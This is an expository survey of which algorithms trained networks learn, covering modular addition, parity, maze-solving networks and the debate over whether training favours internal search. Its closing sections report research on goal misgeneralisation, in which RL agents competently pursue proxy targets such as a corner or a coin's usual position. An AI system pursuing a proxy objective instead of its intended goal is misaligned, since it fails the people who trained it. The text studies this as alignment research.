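For questions, the sign was an attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary just before the network began its answer. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. The published figures imply that about 76% of these 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary, compared with about 40% of the other 20. This difference is too small to predict confidently what any single network will do.

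A head whose presence predicts that a network follows a rule does not necessarily help the network apply it. The researchers forced all heads in the bracket networks to spread their attention evenly, which reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. On the test strings, networks with heads that focused on the nesting violations rejected fewer strings than before, as expected if those heads detected the violations. But networks with another kind of head, which on these strings attended to every position except the violations, rejected more, so those heads had made the networks less likely to apply the rule that their presence predicted.

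This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on the test strings. Some heads behave differently on familiar strings, and when the researchers sorted by that behaviour instead, evening out the attention tended to weaken nesting for both kinds of head. In the question task, the same intervention changed the results by less than one percentage point. The heads usefully indicated a rule, but finding one did not explain how the network applied the rule.

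### The clock and the pizza

Some strings can distinguish counting from nesting because the two are different functions, but the candidate algorithms for modular addition give the same answer on every input. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by $n$, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $n = 59$ and concluded that networks with perfect accuracy used at least two different algorithms.

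Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ with $w = 2\pi k/n$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The "clock" algorithm then adds the two angles, using

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and the matching formula for the sine. This requires multiplying numbers that depend on $a$ by numbers that depend on $b$. The score for each possible answer $c$ is

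$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The "pizza" algorithm works inside the circle. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum or, if the first factor is negative, in exactly the opposite direction. Doubling its angle gives the right sum in both cases. A network can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The scores are then roughly

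$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the clock algorithm adds 300 and 90 degrees, which makes 390, or 30 after a full turn, so the answer is 1. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint of the same two points, which lies at 15 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees. On a circle of radius 1, this midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, while the midpoint for 12 + 1, which has the same answer, is 0.97 away. The pizza algorithm's signal is therefore nearly four times as strong for 12 + 1. For numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and there is no signal.

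Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with a fixed version that weights all inputs equally. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to the clock. Their explanation is that attention can multiply, as the clock requires, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute because $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$. Which algorithm is simpler then depends on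 the operations available to the network, just as a program's length depends on the programming language.

Some networks learned neither of these algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

### One algorithm or two?

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm. They start from a formula for the input to a typical neuron in the first layer after attention:

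$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$$

The phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ activate the neuron most. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together encode only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons encode both points separately. The neurons don't encode the clock's added angle in either case.

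Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined more than 700 trained networks. With both ordinary and fixed attention, most neurons responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, as they should if the phases are equal. They also downloaded two of the original networks, one of each supposed type. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group of neurons, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

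This is good evidence that the original contrast was too sharp, but the two groups of networks still differ somewhat. Networks with ordinary attention had more neurons with unequal phases, and a few of their neurons also contained the kind of term that multiplication would produce. One of the original tests, which compares how the output responds to small changes in each input, still separated the two groups on average, though not in every case. The phase analysis also assumes that each neuron follows the formula above.

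McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks as using versions of one method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

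Each frequency in the networks acts as an approximate remainder. One of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks relied mainly on the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When the two inputs are equal, the pizza's extra factor is 1, and the correct answer scores 1 at each frequency, or 3 in total. An answer that is wrong by 7 scores 0.99 at frequency 17, almost the same as the correct answer. But it scores −0.62 at frequency 3 and 0.19 at frequency 44, so its total is only 0.56.

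McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to different implementations of breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting the nearest points first. Programmers call these the same algorithm even when they use different data structures. By that standard the clock and the pizza are one algorithm, since both combine evidence from several frequencies. They are two by a stricter standard that also considers how each frequency's evidence is computed. If the choice of frequencies counts as well, there are thousands, because three frequencies can be picked from 29 in 3,654 ways.

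He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo $n = 23$. Each neuron began with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with just one. For a simplified network, they proved that a frequency comes to dominate a neuron if it starts out large and its phases in the two layers are already well matched. A new seed therefore gives individual neurons different frequencies, but the neurons together still covered all 11, so the network as a whole worked the same way.

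There is no neutral way to count algorithms, and the useful level of detail depends on what someone wants to predict. Descriptions at all three levels give the same sums but lead to different predictions about how damage affects a network. If only one circle remains, the pizza description implies errors that depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$, and the clock description does not. Anyone who claims that gradient descent picked the simpler of two algorithms therefore has to specify which differences make them separate algorithms.

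### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Networks that use different internal methods can perform equally well on inputs of lengths seen in training but differently on longer ones. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through 100 shuffles, reporting the order after each one. They considered four possible methods, including the obvious one, applying the shuffles one at a time, and found signs of only two.

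The first algorithm is associative. It merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merges the results in the same way until one shuffle remains. Eight shuffles become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of seven consecutive steps. A hundred shuffles take seven rounds. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same.

The second method first halves the number of possible orders. Every shuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps between two objects, and the model tracks whether the running total is even or odd (its parity). This leaves 3 of 6 possible orders for three objects, or 60 of 120 for five. The model then finds the right one among these by a merging process like the first method's.

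To identify the method, Li and colleagues copied internal activity from one run of a model into another and recorded when the answer changed. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current order, or just its parity, from each layer. They caution that a model could show the expected pattern without following the method exactly.

Changing the order of the training data was enough to change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity methods, whether or not they had been pre-trained on ordinary text. Pythia models mostly used the associative method if pre-trained and the parity method if not. Model size made little difference. After training on predicting parity alone, even the pre-trained Pythia models switched to the parity method.

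The associative method has fewer parts, and models that learned it generally reached a lower loss sooner. They also tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. Models with the parity method could still get the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right. By the low-hanging fruit argument, training may still produce the parity method because knowing the parity saves one bit on every prediction, even before the model can do anything else. These models did learn parity first, over the full length of the training sequences, and only then learned the exact order. The associative models improved on both together.

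### When the simple rule is out of reach

Parity was the easy part of the shuffling task, but in other settings it is known to be hard for gradient descent to learn. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on strings of random bits where the label was the parity of a hidden half of the positions. The program is short, but the network has to find out which half matters. For 16 bits there are 12,870 possible halves, and a guess that is wrong about even one position matches the labels only half the time. Parity was probably easier in the shuffling task because the models received the correct order after every step, so they could learn to update the parity one shuffle at a time.

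A small transformer and an ordinary fully connected network both reliably learned the exact hidden parity rule from 8,000 examples of 16 bits. The examples covered at most an eighth of the possible inputs, so many other functions also fitted them. One such function gives the correct output for each example and 0 for every other input. Its average sensitivity would be about 2, compared with 8 for the parity rule, so it is simpler by that measure. The parity rule is far simpler by program length, so in this experiment program length correctly predicted which of the two functions the networks would learn.

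They stopped agreeing with it as the strings grew, even though the program barely gets longer. With ten times as much data, the fully connected network could learn the rule for 22 bits. The transformer had more trouble, and after 10,000 training steps on 80,000 examples of 18 bits, it got only 50.6% of its own training data right, no better than guessing. With 100,000 steps it learned the rule perfectly, so the first failure was due to slow training.

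When Paren made some labels wrong, the transformer performed better than the fully connected network, which tended to memorise the errors. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in the transformer, and argues that the same bias can prevent learning. To test this, Paren combined five short parities that each matched the label 60% of the time with one longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both types of network usually failed to use the longer parity once it had ten or more bits, although they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Paren then supplied new examples at every step, which made memorising impossible. The fully connected network improved, but the transformer often did worse than before.

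It is less clear that a preference for the easy features caused this. With new examples at every step, the transformer also failed on parities of 12 or more bits when there were no easy features, though it trained for only a tenth as many steps in that test. Besides its different architecture, the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters as the other network, a lower learning rate and additional safeguards against overfitting.

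None of the measures of simplicity that ignore the network predicts all of these results. Program length predicts the 16-bit parity result but not the results for two-layer bracket networks, and sensitivity fails on the 16-bit parity. Which rule is simplest in these tasks depends on the architecture and the training settings, and even when those are fixed, the random seed sometimes determines which rule the network learns. Forecasting the learned rule therefore requires a measure that takes the architecture and the training method into account.

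## Which path-finding procedure maze networks learn

Mazes suit this question because several procedures for solving them are well known, and researchers can design mazes on which those procedures give different answers. The forum post *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* proposes experiments that change the size of the maze, add loops and remove all the walls. A network that has learned a general procedure should handle more of these changes than one that has memorised patterns from its training mazes.

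### Three procedures on one small maze

In this maze, the start is A and the goal is L.

```
+---+---+---+---+
| A   B   C   D |
+---+   +---+   +
| E   F   G | H |
+   +---+   +---+
| I | J   K   L |
+---+---+---+---+
```

The only route is A–B–F–G–K–L, which takes five steps.

In wall-following, a walker inside the maze keeps one hand on the wall. With the right hand, this means turning right wherever possible, otherwise going straight, otherwise turning left, and turning back only at a dead end. From A, the walker goes to B, F, E and I, returns through E to F, continues to G, K and J, and returns to K before reaching L. This takes 11 moves, and deleting the detours leaves the route.

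Dead-end filling works on a map of the whole maze. A dead end is a cell with only one open neighbour, and the procedure repeatedly fills every dead end except the start and the goal. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that filling a dead end preserves the solution and can turn the next cell into a new dead end. Here the first round fills H, I and J, the second fills D and E, and the third fills C, which leaves the six cells of the route open.

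Breadth-first search spreads outwards from the start, A, and labels each cell with its distance from A. B gets 1, C and F get 2, and so on until L gets 5. It then steps back from L to a neighbour labelled 4, from there to one labelled 3, and so on to A.

A loop-free maze has exactly one route between any two cells, so all three procedures give the same answer and differ only in their intermediate steps. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) uses this fact to build training data containing the steps of five strategies for each of 7.2 million loop-free mazes.

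The procedures also give different answers when a maze has loops. Removing the wall between G and H opens a second route from B to G, through C, D and H. Dead-end filling then removes only E, I and J and leaves both routes open. Breadth-first search returns the five-step route. Wall-following finds the same route when it follows the right-hand wall, but a seven-step route when it follows the left-hand wall.

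Wall-following can also miss the goal if the goal touches only an island of walls detached from the wall the walker is following. It also fails in an open room of 3 × 3 cells with the goal in the middle, because a walker who starts in a corner circles the eight outer cells forever. A detached island always has a loop around it, so loop-free training mazes never contain one.

| | Wall-following | Dead-end filling | Breadth-first search |
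|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Position and direction | One bit per cell | A distance per cell |
| Steps in the maze above | 11 moves | 3 rounds | 5 waves out, 5 steps back |
| Same maze without the G–H wall | One route, not always the shortest | Both routes | The shortest route |
| Open room, goal in the middle | Never arrives | Leaves the whole room open | A shortest route |

All three procedures fit in a few lines of code, so a change of programming language could easily change which is shortest. On a machine that updates every cell at once, dead-end filling is particularly compact. Let $x_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is open and 0 if it is filled. Each round applies the same rule to every cell other than the start and the goal:

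$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if at least two connected neighbours are open} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Breadth-first search on such a machine has to track distances and make a second pass. Wall-following leaves most of the machine's capacity unused because only one cell matters at a time.

### A network that seems to fill dead ends

Many convolutional networks are close to being such a machine, since they apply the same small calculation at every position in an image. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) built one that is also recurrent, meaning that it applies the same block of layers repeatedly. A user can therefore run it for longer on a larger maze. The paper describes such systems as inventing a scalable algorithm without supervision of the individual steps.

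According to Knutson and colleagues, the network's training set contained 50,000 loop-free mazes of 9 × 9 pixels, which is 5 × 5 cells plus the walls between them. The start was always a dead end. The network had to output an image with the route in white. All three procedures fit these data equally well.

One researcher trained the same kind of network on 9 × 9 mazes, ran it on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations. The plots suggested that the network used a version of dead-end filling. It seemed to begin by marking the start and the goal as positive and the obvious dead ends as negative. The marks then spread along the corridors. They stopped at each junction until all but one of its passages had a mark, which always happens eventually in a maze without loops. They then continued as positive if any of those marks was positive, and as negative otherwise.

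The researcher attributed the result to the procedure's speed. Training stopped the network after a random number of iterations and scored its output at that point, so a procedure that finished early would have a lower loss. This should favour procedures that need few iterations, which are not necessarily those with the shortest programs. Each maze also had only one route, so the network never had to find the shortest of several.

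Plots of a single maze are weak evidence of which algorithm a network has learned. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) gives much better evidence. It compares the output of a dead-end-filling program with that of Bansal and colleagues' original network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops. The outputs agreed on 98.8% of the mazes, including those where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. When a maze contained a loop, the network typically left the loop in its output.

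### Changing more than the size

Knutson and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned a scalable algorithm. Earlier tests had mostly used larger mazes. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every larger maze they tried, up to 99 × 99 pixels.

They compared it with an implicit network from another group. A recurrent network computes internal states $u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d)$ from the maze image $d$ and stops after a chosen number of steps. An implicit network looks for a state that $T$ leaves unchanged, $u^* = T(u^*, d)$, and reads the answer from that state. The implicit network was nearly perfect on smaller mazes, but its accuracy declined on mazes larger than 59 × 59.

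They then let the start be any cell, not just a dead end. On a loop-free maze, this should not affect any of the three procedures. Yet on 9 × 9 mazes, the size used in training, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and the implicit network's from 100% to 94%. Extra iterations did not help, and accuracy fell further the more exits the start had.

Dead-end filling therefore cannot be a complete description of the recurrent network. The steps inferred from the plots might explain some of the errors. Suppose F is the start in the small maze above. Dead-end filling still finds the route F–G–K–L. But if positive marks spread from the start and override negative ones, B and E also become positive, although neither is on the route. This error doesn't appear when the start has only one exit, because that exit must be on the route. Knutson and colleagues found that many mistakes were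 in the start cell or right next to it. In other failures, large pieces of the route were missing, so this can be only part of the explanation.

The last change added loops to the mazes by opening each remaining wall with a fixed probability. Accuracy dropped sharply for both networks, as expected if both had learned something like dead-end filling. The implicit network's outputs often looked like the result of dead-end filling with some segments missing.

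Accuracy on the test mazes rose sharply when the training data included loops, even when the probability of opening a wall was only 1%. A 5 × 5 maze without loops has 16 interior walls, so at that rate about 15% of the training mazes would contain a loop. But the retrained networks became worse at solving larger mazes. The added loops ruled out the old rule, but the networks' outputs did not clearly match breadth-first search or any other known algorithm.

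Knutson and colleagues conclude that the original network partially learned dead-end filling, and ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. The results support the weaker claim that the network learned a procedure that is simple to run on its architecture and correct on nearly all mazes resembling its training mazes. The procedure also depended on an incidental property of the start position, which the researchers would have missed if they had varied only maze size.

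### Looking at the intermediate steps

Knutson and colleagues claim only that the network "emulates" dead-end filling, which they distinguish from matching its steps. They cite earlier work that found some evidence of a step-by-step match, but their own measurements complicate that interpretation. Dead-end filling makes no further changes once no dead ends are left, whereas on most mazes the recurrent network's internal state kept jumping between two points long after its answer was correct.

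Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, found another difference. They ran Bansal and colleagues' network on 32 mazes, and it solved all of them at every iteration from the 25th to the 120th. When they ran it again and froze each pixel's internal state as soon as that pixel's answer stopped changing, it solved none. When they waited two more iterations before freezing, it solved 28, and when they waited four, it solved all 32.

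Freezing would do no harm in textbook dead-end filling, where a filled cell needs no further updates. The network's pixels evidently pass on something besides their answers for a few iterations after those answers are settled. It could be information about timing, but Zhou and colleagues did not identify it, and they tested only one trained copy. The network may still fill dead ends, but less directly than the textbook procedure does.

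### Transformers that write out a route

A transformer trained on mazes usually receives the maze as text instead of an image. The text lists which cells are connected, then gives the start and the goal, and the network continues with the route, one cell at a time. It has to choose correctly at the first fork before it has written anything. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot use one layer for each step of a long route, so it must process several steps at once or use a shortcut.

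*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) studied two small transformers, one trained on mazes with forks and the other on mazes without. On new 6 × 6 loop-free mazes with forks, the first wrote the exact route 82.4% of the time and ended at the goal 99.2% of the time. For the second, the figures were 24.2% and 94.5%. Both models' incorrect routes often passed through a wall and still ended at the goal. Reaching the goal was evidently easier to learn than avoiding walls. On 7 × 7 mazes, the first transformer got fewer than 30% of the routes exactly right but still reached the goal 98.4% of the time.

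The same transformer did contain a map of the maze. The researchers trained linear classifiers to read the positions of the walls from its activity at a single token, the one marking the beginning of the route. These classifiers could reconstruct most of the maze from the second layer. The map became clearer during the periods of training when performance improved most. In the other transformer, the researchers found an attention head that focused mainly on cells one step away along open passages.

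A network may not use a map that can be read from its internal state. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a recurrent transformer that solves 30 × 30 mazes. Classifiers could read information about the route from its internal state, but deleting the directions in that state that the classifiers relied on did about as much damage as deleting random ones.

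Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, got a clearer result by changing the transformer's internal map of the maze. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the transformer's internal activity with a few active features at a time. In one transformer, almost every connection in the maze had its own feature. Turning on the feature for a connection that did not exist could make the transformer plan a path through it. Turning features off was less effective. In a second transformer, which also used a general feature shared by all connections, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases.

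This is good evidence that the transformers use an internal map, but it doesn't show how they get from the map to a route, because all the procedures above could use the same map. Work on other path-finding tasks suggests that networks can find routes in more than one way. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports a transformer that finds short paths by comparing distances between learned representations, and contrasts it with an earlier six-layer transformer that worked through trees step by step across its layers.

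Depth limits how far a step-by-step method can see. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction for depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up. With $k$ layers, it can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, so six layers give 9 steps and eight give 33. The paper proves that gradient-based training can reach this construction if the training data include suitable worked steps. The maze transformers above saw only finished routes, so the proof does not show that they would learn to search.

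### Does gradient descent favour search?

Whether trained networks search matters beyond mazes because some accounts of how AI systems could go wrong assume that a network searches internally for ways to achieve a goal. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training should favour search because it is compact. A network that stores the right action for every situation needs a long description, while one that stores an objective and a search method can compute actions as needed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, similarly argued that search with a simple objective encodes behaviour much more compactly than a large collection of situation-specific rules.

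The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) replies that this argument considers only the length of the program, not the computation needed to run it. A human programmer often writes a search because the code is short and computer time is plentiful. A network in training has a fixed amount of computation per pass, perhaps 50 sequential steps, and limited working memory. Any computation it uses to try out options is unavailable for a better direct rule. According to the post, these limits should favor something closer to a bundle of heuristics.

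The post also gives a reason to doubt that gradient descent puts much pressure on description length. The instructions for a brain have to fit into a genome, but large networks have parameters to spare. In the comments, one defender of the compactness argument says that behaviours with short descriptions take up more volume in parameter space. The post's author responds with the example of a network that is a single square matrix. A random matrix almost certainly has no description shorter than itself, even if each simple behaviour takes up more volume than any particular complicated one.

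Recurrent networks may be under more pressure to learn procedures with short descriptions. Musat's theorem suggests that penalising large weights could favour short programs in these networks, if training finds small enough weights. The low-hanging fruit argument gives a separate reason to expect heuristics, because each one can reduce the loss before the network has learned a complete search procedure.

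Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses it for processes that evaluate many candidates and return the best, whereas Wentworth means general problem solving, which can rely on abstractions and shortcuts and need not try many options. Dead-end filling is not search in the narrow sense, because it never compares candidate routes, and it is not general problem solving either. The researcher who inferred it from the plots called it technically a learned optimiser, because it can connect any start to any goal in a loop-free maze, but one too limited to be much evidence about more capable systems. *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* expects that a maze transformer that learns to search will do so using heuristics, such as treating a whole corridor as a single step.

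The post critical of search makes an exception for randomised mazes, where a network might find few regularities to exploit and search might be nearly as efficient as any alternative. The recurrent maze network only partly tests this exception, because its mazes were random but never contained loops, a regularity that dead-end filling exploits. Dead-end filling is also both short and fast, so the result is compatible with a preference for either short or fast algorithms.

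Training networks on the same mazes with different iteration limits could separate a preference for short programs from a preference for fast ones. The mazes would need loops, and the candidates would be a short, slow procedure and a longer, faster one. If running time determines which procedure networks learn, they should learn the faster one under tight limits and the shorter one under loose limits. If program length determines it, they should learn the shorter one whenever the limit allows enough iterations to run it.

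## Mazes in which two targets coincide during training

Bansal and colleagues' network could read the goal of each maze from the image, so the only open question was how it found a route. In some other maze experiments, two possible targets are always in the same place during training, so an agent's success does not show which one it has learned to seek.

These experiments use reinforcement learning. A network controls an agent, such as a mouse in a maze, by taking in an image of the surroundings and choosing a move. The agent receives a numerical reward when it succeeds, and gradient steps raise the probability of moves that tend to lead to reward. The resulting rule for choosing moves is the agent's policy. The image does not indicate what earns the reward, so the policy can come to depend on anything that reliably accompanies the reward.

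### A green arrow at the exit

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed a test of this kind. Researchers would train an agent to solve mazes in which a green arrow marked the exit, then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. An agent that got lost would have failed to generalise, while one that went to the exit would have learned the intended target. Hubinger worried most about an agent that navigated the new mazes skilfully but went to the wrong place, such as the arrow. The arrow would then be a proxy, a target that coincides with the intended one in training but may not later.

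Hubinger predicted that agents would tend to learn proxies that are easier to pursue than the intended target and simpler to specify in terms of the input. A green arrow, for instance, is a patch of distinctive colour, whereas recognising an exit may require looking at how the walls are arranged. Another post by Hubinger, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), suggests training agents where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing them where those objectives conflict. Researchers could then change the network's size or inductive biases to see whether it learns a different proxy.

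Hubinger recognised that an experiment may show something trivial if its environment is built to make two targets identical, because training then gives the agent no reason to choose the intended one. Most later experiments used such environments, so they are mainly useful for learning which target agents choose and why.

### The first demonstrations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent saw only the pixels and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

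| Game | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| CoinRun, an obstacle course | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, often missing the coin |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line, anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
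| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The 89% comes from 102 trials and excludes trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. In the last game, the agent earned a reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Collecting every key was sensible while keys were scarce but wasted time once they were plentiful. Key collection was an imperfect proxy for reward even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned it partly because keys turn up more often than rewards.

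This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent on out-of-distribution inputs but pursues a target other than the intended one. If an agent trained on a reward $R$ acts as though it were maximising a different reward $R'$, then $R'$ is its behavioural objective. The term describes the agent's behaviour without making any claim about its internal workings. Another 2022 paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

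Competence also needs a definition, since almost any sequence of moves maximises some reward. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is heading for some goal. In the second, it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly in front of it. They calculate the path's probability under each explanation, averaging over the possible goals or rules, and count the agent as goal-directed if the first probability is higher. They tried this on scripted walkers in a small grid. A walker that went efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to rely on simpler signs of competence.

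In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. But agents still used the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always reached the cheese.

A short description of a proxy can also be wrong. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. When researchers made the wall permeable to test this, the agent went through it in all 114 cases and kept moving right. But the training method also used a second output, the critic, which predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The two outputs came to depend on different proxies even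 though they shared their early layers. This may be because the simplest sufficient cue depends on what the output is for. The critic has to estimate how close the reward is, which the wall indicates, while choosing moves requires only a direction.

### A ready explanation

Simplicity bias seems to explain these results well, but the argument for it in the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is presented as a guess, and the post reports no experiments. It compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", and suggests that the first goal takes fewer parameters to encode and therefore fills more of parameter space. This is the volume explanation applied to goals. The comparison favors the first goal, since an agent could learn to go to the coin without also learning to go to the end.

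In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a mouse in an open grid of 11 × 11 cells, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. They tracked regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent earns on average and the most it could earn. They also tracked an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions.

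Training went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the estimated coefficient, which measures complexity, averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell at each transition. The agents therefore first learned the policies that favoured the corner, which were simpler by a measure defined independently of the order of learning. If the cheese is always in the corner, training gives the agent no incentive to go beyond these policies.

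This is the best evidence that a network can learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is simple, but it has two qualifications. First, the coefficient depends on the loss, and these values were measured on a mixture of levels in which going to the corner and going to the cheese earn different rewards. If the cheese were always in the corner, both policies would be optimal and their coefficients would be different. Second, the free-energy theorem, which Elliott and colleagues extended to reinforcement learning, describes an ideal Bayesian learner rather than gradient descent.

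A fixed corner is plausibly simpler than a movable piece of cheese, because the agent does not have to find the corner in the image. A similar argument seems to apply to the yellow gem, although a closer study found a different cause. "Yellow thing" looks simpler than "line" because the image gives the colour of each pixel directly, whereas a network has to work out a shape from several pixels.

### Colour, shape and colour channels

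Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first examined the images that the agents received. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent gets a version shrunk to 64 × 64, in which each cell of the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In the 100 random levels they checked, the line had disappeared completely from about half and the gem from about a fifth, so an agent that went to the gem often had no red line to choose. The yellow of the gem was also a slightly different shade from the yellow of the line.

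They therefore built a simpler version. Every maze had 5 × 5 cells and no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The line and the gem were clearly visible and had pure colours. Training took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The researchers measured an agent's competence at navigating separately from its preference between the two objects. They measured competence by the average number of steps the agent took to reach an object, which was 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached one object before the other. Even a perfectly consistent agent would score below 100%, because it sometimes walks over the other object on its way. When the second object was invisible, this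 happened about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated 80% as a full preference.

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds and differed only in their random seeds. When they were offered a yellow gem and a red line, most went to the gem, as in the original experiment, although several showed no preference. When the researchers made the line green instead of red, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. In both tests the gem had the training colour and the line had the training shape, so a general preference for colour over shape should have produced the same choice each time.

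The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this to the agent:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | Bright | Bright | Blank |
| Yellow gem | Bright | Bright | Blank |
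| Red line | Bright | Blank | Blank |
| Green line | Blank | Bright | Blank |

An agent can find the yellow line by using only the green channel. If it then meets a yellow gem and a red line, it goes to the gem because the red line does not appear in that channel. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. If the line is green instead, both objects appear in the channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that such agents go to the line. An agent that uses only the red channel should do the reverse, going to the gem when the line is green and to the line when it is red, because only the red line appears in its channel.

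The textures in the game's backgrounds help explain why so many agents ignored the red line in particular. They are not evenly spread over the three channels, so objects stand out more in some channels than in others. Among 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, with many showing no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and this relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents.

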